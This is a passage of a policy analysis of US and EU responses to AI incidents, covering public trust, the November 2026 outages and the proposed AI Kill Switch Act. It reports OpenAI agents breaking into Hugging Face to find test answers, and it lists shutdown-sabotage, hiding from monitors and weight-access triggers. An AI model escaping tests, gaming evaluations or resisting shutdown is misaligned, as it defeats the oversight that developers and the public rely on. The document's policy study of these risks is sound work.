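The events of 2026 fit poorly with the simplest version of the warning-shot theory, in which an alarming incident wins over the public and a law soon follows. Most Americans had wanted more regulation before July, so there was little need for an incident to persuade them. The difficulty was that they didn't care enough about the issue to punish politicians for ignoring it. Their interest grew after July, but inflation still mattered to about three times as many people.

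Kingdon's version explains the events better. The break-ins and the warnings that followed made AI a more pressing problem, and legislators had proposals ready. But the political climate was unfavorable, mainly because the president opposed new rules and neither party had united behind a bill. Europe had passed its law before the incidents, so it could begin enforcing it without waiting for a new political majority. That supports Elmore's advice to prepare before an incident, though the advice applies to writing laws as much as to educating the public.

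Soares's more pessimistic view is harder to judge. Governments came nowhere near the coordination he thinks is necessary, but they had less reason to try because these incidents did far less damage than COVID-19. It is also early. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even with the damage on television and years of earlier work on the subject. The same interval after the July disclosures would end in December 2027.

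## Would people believe the official account of an AI incident?

People could see television footage of the oil that the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in Alaska, so they didn't have to take the government's word for it. A model that altered drug doses or copied itself onto rented computers would leave little to film. People would depend on officials and the company to tell them what had happened, and some wouldn't believe what they were told.

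Disbelief in the official account can divide the public even when the parties agree about policy. Suppose 80% of the people in each party who believe a model killed patients would support an order to shut it down, and nobody else would. If 75% of one party and 50% of the other believe the model was responsible, support for the order will be 60% in the first party (80% of 75%) and 40% in the second. A pollster might conclude from that 20-point gap that one party had turned against AI regulation, when the parties actually disagreed about whether the model killed the patients.

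Attribution, or working out what or who caused an incident, is often slow. In the hospital case, investigators would have to rule out a faulty software connection, a mistaken instruction from staff and a hacker who fed the model false records. They would need logs from the developer and the hospital chain, which would both be expecting lawsuits.

Even a cooperative company can get the cause wrong. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft published a likely explanation that September. In November, it told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, that the explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until the following March, according to the board's 2024 report.

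Many people would benefit from doubt about the cause in the meantime. The developer would rather blame the hospital's software, and an opposition politician could say that the president had exaggerated. The president's supporters might find a foreign hacker easier to accept than a failure by a company he had praised. They could all keep the cause in doubt until the goodwill of the first weeks had faded, without having to prove another explanation.

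### A week of outages in November

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft also denied that AI agents had caused its outage.

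Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that people online quickly blamed rogue AI agents. On November 16, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin added to the speculation by suggesting that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing.

A less dramatic connection to AI soon emerged. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than ever, and organizations were rushing to patch them, which can break things. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said a patch had done so at the NSA after an urgent warning about PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

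Officials and legislators agreed on most of this but described it differently. At a House hearing on November 18, Clayton called the outages "unrelated". Democratic Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were "not coincidences", because everyone was frantically patching (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Both could be right, since separate failures can result from the same rush to patch. But a viewer who saw only those two remarks might think one of the men was hiding something.

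Some engineers doubted even the indirect connection. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures like these had been happening for decades.

Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46% of likely voters thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, even though officials had already denied an attack several times when the survey began, a week after the first outage. 28% thought the outages were a coincidence, and 26% weren't sure. The survey covered 1,050 likely voters on November 18, 19 and 22.

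Suspicion of an attack barely differed by party. *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?*, on the conservative site Conservative HQ, reports that 48% of Democrats, 46% of Republicans and 43% of unaffiliated voters suspected one. Prominent Democrats and administration officials had attributed the outages largely to patching, so neither party's followers had a reason to take a side. Agreement among leaders may therefore prevent a partisan gap without persuading people to believe them.

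The 46% figure probably overstates firm disbelief. Voters could choose a coordinated attack or a coincidence, but most officials believed that hurried patching had made unconnected failures more likely, which fits neither answer. Some voters may have chosen "coordinated attack" because "coincidence" sounded naive. The survey also didn't ask whether AI was involved.

Many people also misjudged how often major outages were happening. Two-thirds of Americans thought they had been happening more often than usual, according to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026). Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million American reports in the week ending November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five, Walker reports.

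On November 24, news broke that someone had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. Grantham-Philips and colleagues treat the breach as separate from the outages, but it was awkward for officials who had spent a week telling people not to suspect hackers.

The November case shows that the public can be wrong about whether a model caused an incident. Many people might refuse to believe that a model was responsible for a serious incident, or they might wrongly blame a model for an ordinary failure and demand its shutdown.

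### Warnings people ignored and warnings they exceeded

Researchers know more about natural disasters than about AI incidents, and in both, officials may ask people to act on a danger they can't yet see. As Hurricane Irma approached in September 2017, Florida ordered about 6.5 million residents to evacuate. The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh suggested that people were using hurricanes to create panic and advance a climate change agenda, though two days later he hinted that he was leaving too. News outlets carried his doubts far beyond his listeners, UCLA Anderson Review reports.

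In *Political Storms*, Long, Chen and Rohla (2020) found that 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. They compared people who lived within 150 meters of each other, so the two groups faced nearly the same wind and flooding. Earlier hurricanes had produced no such gap, and long-standing habits can't easily explain one that appeared in a single season. The researchers had to infer how people voted, and they can't show how much of the difference was due to Rush Limbaugh's dismissal of the storm warnings.

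Florida's governor and the president were both Republicans at the time. So after an AI incident, a president could lose some of his own supporters if a commentator they trusted called the danger a hoax. Still, the gap was only 11 points, and most people in both groups stayed home.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the utility and federal regulators gave conflicting accounts of the danger. Two days into the crisis, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised the few thousand pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. A survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left. Most of them said that confusing information was one of their reasons.

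People who distrust an official account may ignore the danger, but they may also decide that it is worse than officials admit. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the November outages set off panic buying, even though officials had not recommended it. After an AI incident at one bank, customers of other banks might rush to withdraw cash, and hospitals might switch off software that was working properly.

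False alarms make the next warning harder to believe, but researchers disagree about how much. An evacuation that residents later consider unnecessary can damage trust, according to the Disaster Research Center's *Two Major Ways the Trump Administration is Making Hurricane Evacuations More Difficult*. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more Americans in places where a larger share of warnings proved false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, few gave the earlier false alarm as a reason for not evacuating the second time.

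The results may differ because tornado warnings are frequent and give people only minutes to respond, while hurricanes are rare and leave time to watch the forecast. An AI shutdown would be as rare as a major hurricane but leave as little time as a tornado warning, so neither study is conclusive for that case.

Warnings about AI would also be harder for the public to check. People can see for themselves whether a storm came after a tornado warning, but after a successful AI shutdown, only someone with access to the evidence could tell them whether the danger had been real.

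### What honesty costs

A government might be tempted to sound more certain than it is. In 2021, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues tested the consequences using messages about COVID-19 vaccines. Their experiments included more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read a clear account of its good or bad features.

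Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague communication did not raise acceptance compared with openness about the vaccine's good features, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

Admitting doubt should undermine a shutdown order less than an order for households to disconnect infected computers themselves, because a shutdown takes the model offline whether or not users believe the explanation. The government mainly needs people's trust later, when it asks for an extension or issues another order.

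Officials can also limit the loss of trust by expressing doubt as a numerical range. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty about a number reduced trust only slightly. Most of the reduction came from vague wording, such as saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, while a numerical range had little effect. The experiments used fairly dull statistics, though, and frightened people may be less patient with a range.

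The U.S. government's reversal on masks is a well-known warning against false certainty. In late February 2020, Surgeon General Jerome Adams told the public to stop buying masks because they didn't protect ordinary people, but added that health workers needed them. Many people noticed the tension between those claims. After federal advice changed in April, most people in both parties soon reported wearing masks, so the reversal did not prevent compliance in the short run, though it gave critics an example they repeated for years.

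Nobody has cleanly measured how much the reversal reduced trust. The closest large test comes from Europe, where 17 countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in early 2021 over possible side effects. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* used a survey of more than 35,000 people in 28 countries that was under way at the time. It found that the controversy added relatively little to hesitancy, which had been growing since vaccination began, although trust in institutions was also gradually declining.

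Confusing explanations may do more damage than explanations that change. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and 61% thought that key information was missing. These people were already hesitant, and blaming the communication may have been an easy way to justify their views. Even so, officials can fix an incomprehensible statement more easily than they can avoid ever revising their position.

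### Who could tell the public?

The federal government would start with little credibility. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, only 16% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care, down from 26% in 2024. Trust in federal information about elections and politics fell from 22% to 13%. The survey didn't cover AI incidents, but an administration that few people believe about jobs or inflation is unlikely to be believed much more about a subject they understand less. *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that trust in government information has also become more partisan since President Trump's first term.

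More people trust independent experts. Navigator Research asked Americans in October to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Experts outside government and the AI industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%), AI companies (21%) and an international organization (21%). Seventeen percent trusted none of them. Experts also drew broader support than politicians in the seven-country experiment on pandemic plans.

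The result is a little less encouraging than it sounds, because about half of respondents left independent experts out of their top three, and trusting someone to write rules is different from believing their account of an emergency. Most independent experts would also know little in the first days, because the company would have the logs. Those who did have access might be labeled partisan, as happened to the security researcher who assessed Amazon's findings in June.

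Warnings from company leaders seem to work poorly with conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which liberal and conservative men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

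In the second round, the researchers replaced the executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both groups now found the catastrophic risks plausible. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, though they preferred specific measures, such as a kill switch, to "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently.

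Engagious doesn't identify a sponsor, but the tests were plainly designed to find a message that would build support for safety rules. A company looking for the opposite result might have written the scripts differently. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the results. And small focus groups can't show how many people in the country would react the same way.

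The larger problem is that participants heard only one version of the incident, and it was presented confidently. They did not hear from the security specialists who blamed a badly built test environment. Participants were unconvinced by an opposing script that praised AI's benefits, but that argument is easier to resist than a competing account of the facts. A concrete incident can probably persuade people in both parties, as long as they believe the description of it.

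### What current plans tell the public

Existing rules mostly cover how companies inform governments. The main American and European provisions give the public little during an incident:

| Rule | Who must hear about an incident | How soon | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The state's Office of Emergency Services; another authority, such as the police, if people are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | An annual summary without names, starting in 2027 |
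| The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No immediate announcement |
| The 2016 US presidential directive on cyber incidents | Federal agencies coordinate with one another and the affected organization | No fixed deadline for a public statement | Usually whatever the affected organization decides to announce |

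The American directive told federal responders to generally defer to the affected organization about notifying the public. This makes sense when a company is the victim of a robbery and may need time to secure its systems, but less sense when the company's own model caused the harm.

California also requires large developers to publish a framework for identifying and responding to serious safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the framework to include a plan for informing the public. The specific promises that companies made in 2026 also leave this out. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers when staff should pause a suspicious activity, and Anthropic promised officials that it would report serious jailbreaks.

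### What a better plan would include

The most useful step would be to choose who will explain an incident to the public before anyone knows which party it will embarrass. A plan could name one senior legislator from each party and an independent technical lead, and give each of them a security clearance and guaranteed access to the developer's logs. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has a similar legal safeguard: no more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Leading Democrats on both congressional intelligence committees gave explanations of the November outages that largely supported the administration's, which suggests that cooperation is possible. But a plan can't force politicians to agree, so it should let any of the three publish a short dissent instead of withdrawing.

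Their first statement should give a separate confidence level for each claim. In the hospital example, it might read:

> We have high confidence that the ordering system changed the doses. We have moderate confidence that the AI model did this without a human instruction. We do not yet know why. We have found no sign of the same problem at other hospitals, but we have checked only a third of them.

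Investigators can state one confidence level for what happened and another for the motive or mechanism. This gives people something definite without pretending that investigators know either the motive or the mechanism, and it protects whoever announces the findings if the second claim turns out to be wrong. However, headlines often drop such qualifications. A plan could reduce this problem by saying what evidence would raise or lower each confidence level, so that a later change looks like a normal part of the investigation.

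Officials should give updates at fixed times, perhaps twice a day for the first three days and daily after that, even when there is nothing new. If they speak only when they have news, people speculate whenever they are silent, and critics can accuse them of timing announcements for political effect. Nobody appears to have tested a fixed schedule after an AI incident, but it takes few resources and would at least stop officials from improvising different explanations, as they did in November.

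Many people would first learn of a shutdown when their chatbot stopped answering. The company should be ready to show a notice in the product stating who ordered the shutdown, the reason in one sentence, what still works and when the next update is due. Businesses that build on the model need the same information in a form their software can read. If the company disputes the order, the notice could link to both sides' statements. In June, Anthropic told customers that the government had given the company no details, so customers had to guess whether officials had a good reason.

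Finally, the plan should require a published review by people who neither built the model nor issued the order. They could release a preliminary version after 30 days, about as long as the transportation safety board takes after a crash, and a fuller one within six months. The reviewers should compare the original confidence levels with what investigators later learned, and say plainly what evidence remains secret. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this kind of work until the administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

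Reviewers must be free to conclude that the emergency order was a mistake. Officials might want to delay such an embarrassing conclusion until after an election, so the review's deadline must be set before an incident happens. A government that has admitted one false alarm is more likely to convince skeptics that the next alarm is real.

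## Would a legislature grant shutdown powers, and in what form?

Guaranteeing access to a company's logs, setting a deadline for a public review, and creating a clear power to shut down a model all require a law. The June order had to rely on export rules because there was no clear shutdown power. Congress has sometimes passed emergency laws within weeks of a shock, and its record gives some idea of when it would do so again.

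### Three laws passed in a hurry

| Law | Shock | Days until the president signed | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 45 | 357–66 | 98–1 |
| Bank rescue | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | 18 | 205–228, then 263–171 | 74–25 |
| CARES Act | National emergency over COVID-19, March 13, 2020 | 14 | Voice vote | 96–0 |

The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, passed easily. In the House, 62 Democrats voted against it, but only three Republicans did.

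The vote on the bank rescue was much closer. Two weeks after Lehman failed, the House voted down a plan to let the Treasury spend $700 billion on troubled assets. Republicans opposed it by 133 to 65, although their own president had asked for it. The Dow Jones fell almost 778 points that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, and the House passed the revised version four days after the first vote. Because the plan had changed, it is hard to tell how many members switched their votes because of the crash.

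Senate Democrats twice blocked the CARES Act, which provided about $2 trillion in COVID-19 relief, partly because they wanted more oversight of a $500 billion fund for companies. The Senate passed it 96–0 later that week.

Congress attached conditions to all three laws, even while members were frightened. In 2001, it put a sunset clause on much of the new surveillance power. The Treasury's first draft of the bank rescue was three pages long and barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress restored court review, created a special inspector general and released the money in stages.

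All three laws also passed while the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber, so the return of divided government in January doesn't by itself rule out a new emergency power. But in each case, the president wanted the law.

### When a shock settles nothing

Gun laws show how differently legislatures can respond to the same kind of event. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) examined state legislation from 1989 to 2014. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15% more gun bills. Republican legislatures passed roughly twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions as they otherwise would have. The study found no significant change in how many laws Democratic legislatures passed to tighten or loosen restrictions, but few gun laws pass in any one year, so it could have missed a modest effect.

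Public agreement doesn't guarantee a law. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers. President Obama campaigned for wider checks, but in April 2013 the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. In 2022, a more modest gun bill became law 32 days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, with 15 Republican senators voting for it.

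The outcomes most likely differed because legislators had already taken sides over one remedy and not the other. By 2012, most members of Congress had a record on guns and voters who would punish them for departing from it. In 2008, few members had a public position on buying mortgage assets. The harm from doing nothing also matters, especially when members can see stock prices fall within hours of voting no.

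The politics of AI are still closer to those of the bank rescue than to those of guns, because neither party has a settled position on shutting down a model, though that might change. The gun study suggests that a shock can push policy in either direction, so a legislature could also loosen the rules after an AI incident. For example, it could protect companies from state laws if they say they need to build defenses faster than China does.

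### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The most developed American proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security would issue orders through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, who also work for the president, but wouldn't need their agreement.

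The secretary could act after deciding that any of four things had happened outside a test:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

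The loss-of-control trigger is the broadest. The bill lists examples, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but the definition isn't limited to them. Read literally, it might cover an AI customer service agent that starts trying to keep calls short instead of solving callers' problems.

In the hospital example, a dozen deaths would exceed the bill's threshold, but the secretary would first have to decide that the model had caused them. The loss-of-control trigger, which requires no deaths, would be quicker to use. Officials in a hurry would probably choose whichever trigger needed the least proof, which could make the public wonder how much proof they had.

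An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could suspend particular accounts, end all user access, stop the model from running or shut it down completely. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and tell users about the order where practicable. It would also have to confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify.

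A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of its issuance. The bill doesn't address whether that court could suspend the order while it heard the case, though appeals courts can usually do so.

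The fines reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million a year in revenue from the technology takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would quickly ruin it. A company with $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to disobey for a while. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which would probably worry a large company more than the fines.

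The bill has no sunset clause, and individual orders have no end date. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Nonpublic information from the company is exempt from freedom of information laws. That protects trade secrets, but it could also keep the evidence from people who doubt the official account.

Some technical people think a shutdown power is the wrong priority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would rather require monitoring, because AI systems don't yet seize computers and resist being turned off. Monitoring does have to come first, since nobody can order a shutdown over a problem they haven't noticed. But if Congress waits until a system can resist, the power may come too late to be useful.

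### Would it have covered the July break-ins?

Lieu cites the break-ins as a reason to pass the bill, though it might not have applied to them. He told CNBC in August that advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two reasons the bill might not cover OpenAI's incident. The break-in began during what OpenAI said was an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model involved.

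The government could reasonably reply that an agent inside Hugging Face's servers was no longer in a controlled environment, which the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the phrase covers a test that went wrong. The same argument could arise over Anthropic's three incidents.

Even without the exclusion, it isn't obvious which trigger would apply. Nobody died, and there is no sign of $100 million in damage. Congressman Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful* that the model broke out because finding the answers online was the fastest way to pass its test. OpenAI had asked it to pass the test. OpenAI didn't intend the method, but the loss-of-control trigger refers to an unintended goal. A court might accept the government's broader reading, but the bill should more clearly cover the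 incident that prompted it.

Congress could fix most of this by excluding only what stays inside the test environment and by covering unreleased models. But companies run dangerous tests to find out what their models can do, and some might test less aggressively or be slower to admit an escape if an accident could lead to a shutdown order.

### Is it a power grab?

The day after the bill appeared, the conservative site Townhall claimed in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The article itself is mostly a description of the bill and jokes about time-traveling robots.

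"On a whim" is an exaggeration, because the secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response and defend it in court. Still, the same official would decide whether a vaguely defined event had happened and hear the first appeal. The current secretary, Markwayne Mullin, speculated about AI's role in the November outages. Even voters who aren't libertarians could reasonably want someone else to check the secretary's decisions.

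Democrats have their own reason for caution. Most of them opposed using emergency laws against AI companies when the Trump administration was pressing Anthropic to comply, and the bill would give a similar administration a stronger legal tool. Its Democratic sponsors seem to think the danger from AI justifies that risk, and they may be right, but some of their colleagues could want more protection against a politically motivated shutdown order.

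### A pause instead of a switch

A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would go much further, halting the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban "superintelligent" systems that could surpass human cognition and resist being shut down.

Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it in a September poll of more than 1,300 by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

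A nine-point partisan gap is small for such a radical idea, but the support is probably less firm than it looks. The report doesn't include the question's wording or indicate whether it named Sanders. In Verasight's experiment, naming him somewhat reduced Republican support for a different proposal. Support for a ban also fell in the AI Policy Institute's June poll when people could choose safety requirements instead.

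A pause might prevent a more dangerous model from being built, but it wouldn't stop a finished model that was already altering drug doses, which is what a kill switch is for. Congress could pass either without the other, and legislators who think a pause is extreme might find a kill switch more acceptable by comparison.

### What the European Union can already do

The European Union acted without waiting for a disaster. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, almost three years after the European Commission proposed it. The Commission can now ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Normally the Commission would first evaluate the model or talk to the company about voluntary fixes.

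Unlike the American bill, the law provides for a panel of independent scientific experts that can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Politicians who restrict a model after such an alert can cite a technical judgment that isn't their own. But the Commission can act without an alert, so the panel can't stop it from acting for political reasons.

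European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, the same amount that the American bill's largest daily fine would total over 75 days.

These powers look better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an emergency lasting hours. The AI Act's research exemption also leaves a gap like the one in the American bill. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue for a long time about whether an accidental escape from a laboratory test counts as real-world testing.

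### Disagreements inside each party

Legislators in both parties have proposed several ways to deal with dangerous AI, most of which don't include a government shutdown order:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main idea | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | The government can order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Developers must build a switch, but they decide when to use it | Rand Paul (R) blocked a quick vote on September 16 |
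| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Mark Warner (D) | AI safety | Ted Cruz (R) blocked a quick vote on September 29 |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Federal oversight of the most advanced AI, with limits on state laws | Trahan proposed a major change after the election |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | National standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access | Introduced |
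| Pause proposal | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Stop advanced development until a regulator sets rules | Announced |

Kennedy's AI "kill switch" bill shows how hard the issue was for Republicans in September. The bill would have left companies in control of the switch (Mark, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, 2026), so it was hardly a government power grab. Paul still blocked it, arguing that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day without hearing from people who work in it. Kennedy said his party had "no appetite" for any AI regulation (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

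Kennedy and Warner both asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if even one senator objects, so we can't tell from the two blocked bills how a full vote would have gone. Paul's complaint about procedure has some merit, since Congress wrote the PATRIOT Act quickly and then spent nearly two decades arguing about parts of it.

Republicans who want a shutdown power disagree about whether the government or the company should control it. Other Republicans would rather set standards, leave the problem to industry or hold hearings first. Democrats are more willing to regulate, but they range from Trahan, who has worked with Republicans on oversight rules, to Casar, who wants development to stop.

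### What the midterms changed

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, according to the Associated Press count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they could end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, even though AI didn't decide how most people voted.

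Those totals would let Democrats pass a bill in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Moran, Kennedy and Hawley have shown interest, but an override would require many more Republicans.

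Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, Giella reports. He might make an exception for a shutdown power that his own administration would use. But he might see little need for it, because the June order suggests that officials think export rules already let them act. A shutdown law with proper checks would also limit the president as well as empower him.

The election has already changed what Democrats ask for. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing their own obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that no revised bill text has followed, so Obernolte may not have agreed.

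House Democrats also elected Lieu to the fourth-highest post in their leadership on November 18. He wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. That looks unlikely, because the bill hasn't left committee and other bills are competing for the last few weeks. If time runs out, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then help set the agenda in a House that his party controls. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are planning many other AI bills for January. They could easily pass several narrower ones first.

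An incident that killed people could change all of this. If the president asked for a shutdown power the next day, Congress could grant it within about two to six weeks, judging by the earlier laws. If he blamed the hospital and called the rest a hoax, Democrats would probably pass a bill that he could veto, and the parties might then take firm sides on the remedy, as they did over guns.

### Which safeguards would cost time

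Several safeguards could make a shutdown power easier for skeptics to accept. Their cost in speed depends mainly on whether officials have to satisfy them before or after issuing an order. These time scales are rough estimates:

| Safeguard | Delay if it must come before the order | Delay if it can come afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated steps, starting with the mildest | Minutes to hours for each step that fails | None if officials can go straight to a shutdown |
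| Technical finding by an independent body | Hours to days | None |
| Approval by a judge | Hours to days | None |
| Vote in Congress | Days to weeks | None |

A model that is copying itself could keep spreading before a hearing takes place, so most checks should come after a shutdown. American surveillance law already takes this approach in emergencies. The attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. Later checks can't prevent a mistaken shutdown, but they can shorten it.

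Graduated steps are probably the easiest safeguard to agree on. They would let most users keep the service when suspending a few accounts is enough. The AI Kill Switch Act only tells the secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare for milder steps, such as throttling a model or moving users to an earlier version. Congress could make that preparation mandatory. The preparation would cost companies money in advance but save time in an emergency, because officials could order something short of a full shutdown.

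An independent technical finding should do most to persuade people who distrust the administration, judging by the experiment on pandemic plans by Flores and colleagues. Congress could make a shutdown order lapse after 72 hours unless a standing panel confirmed that the incident had probably happened. The panel would need security clearances and access to the company's logs in advance, or arranging them would use up the 72 hours. Its members would also need protection from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has become skeptical of laws that limit the president's power to fire officials.

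Court review mainly reassures companies and people who worry about government power. The bill's path to the appeals court is useful, but a case could take months, and the company would lose customers while it waited. A deadline for a first ruling, perhaps 14 days, would help. Judges aren't AI experts, so they would probably defer to the government on the technical facts unless the independent panel had disagreed with it.

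A time limit may matter more than any of these, judging by the German experiment on lockdowns. It also means that an emergency continues only if its supporters win a vote. In 2019, Congress voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued. If the declaration had expired after 30 days, he would have needed majorities in both chambers to keep it.

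Legislatures can make temporary powers permanent, as Congress did in 2006 when it renewed the PATRIOT Act and made 14 of its 16 temporary surveillance provisions permanent. The other two stayed in force until 2020, with a short lapse and some changes. A short time limit on each shutdown order would probably reassure people more than a distant end date for the whole law, because they would see the limit take effect while they still cared about the incident.

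Holding a congressional vote 30 days after a shutdown order against an AI model seems about right. Investigators would have had time to publish a preliminary account, and public goodwill would not yet have faded much. After 90 days, users would be tired of the shutdown and the parties would probably be more divided.

None of these safeguards has been tested in a poll about a shutdown order, so their effect on public support is uncertain. They could also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a congressional recess. At the end of September, Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the November 3 election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A 30-day order issued that week would have expired before Congress could vote on it, and a dangerous model could have come back online. The law could require leaders to recall Congress. It could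 also require throttling for another two weeks after an order expires, instead of restoring full access immediately.

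## How would the public probably split after a more serious incident?

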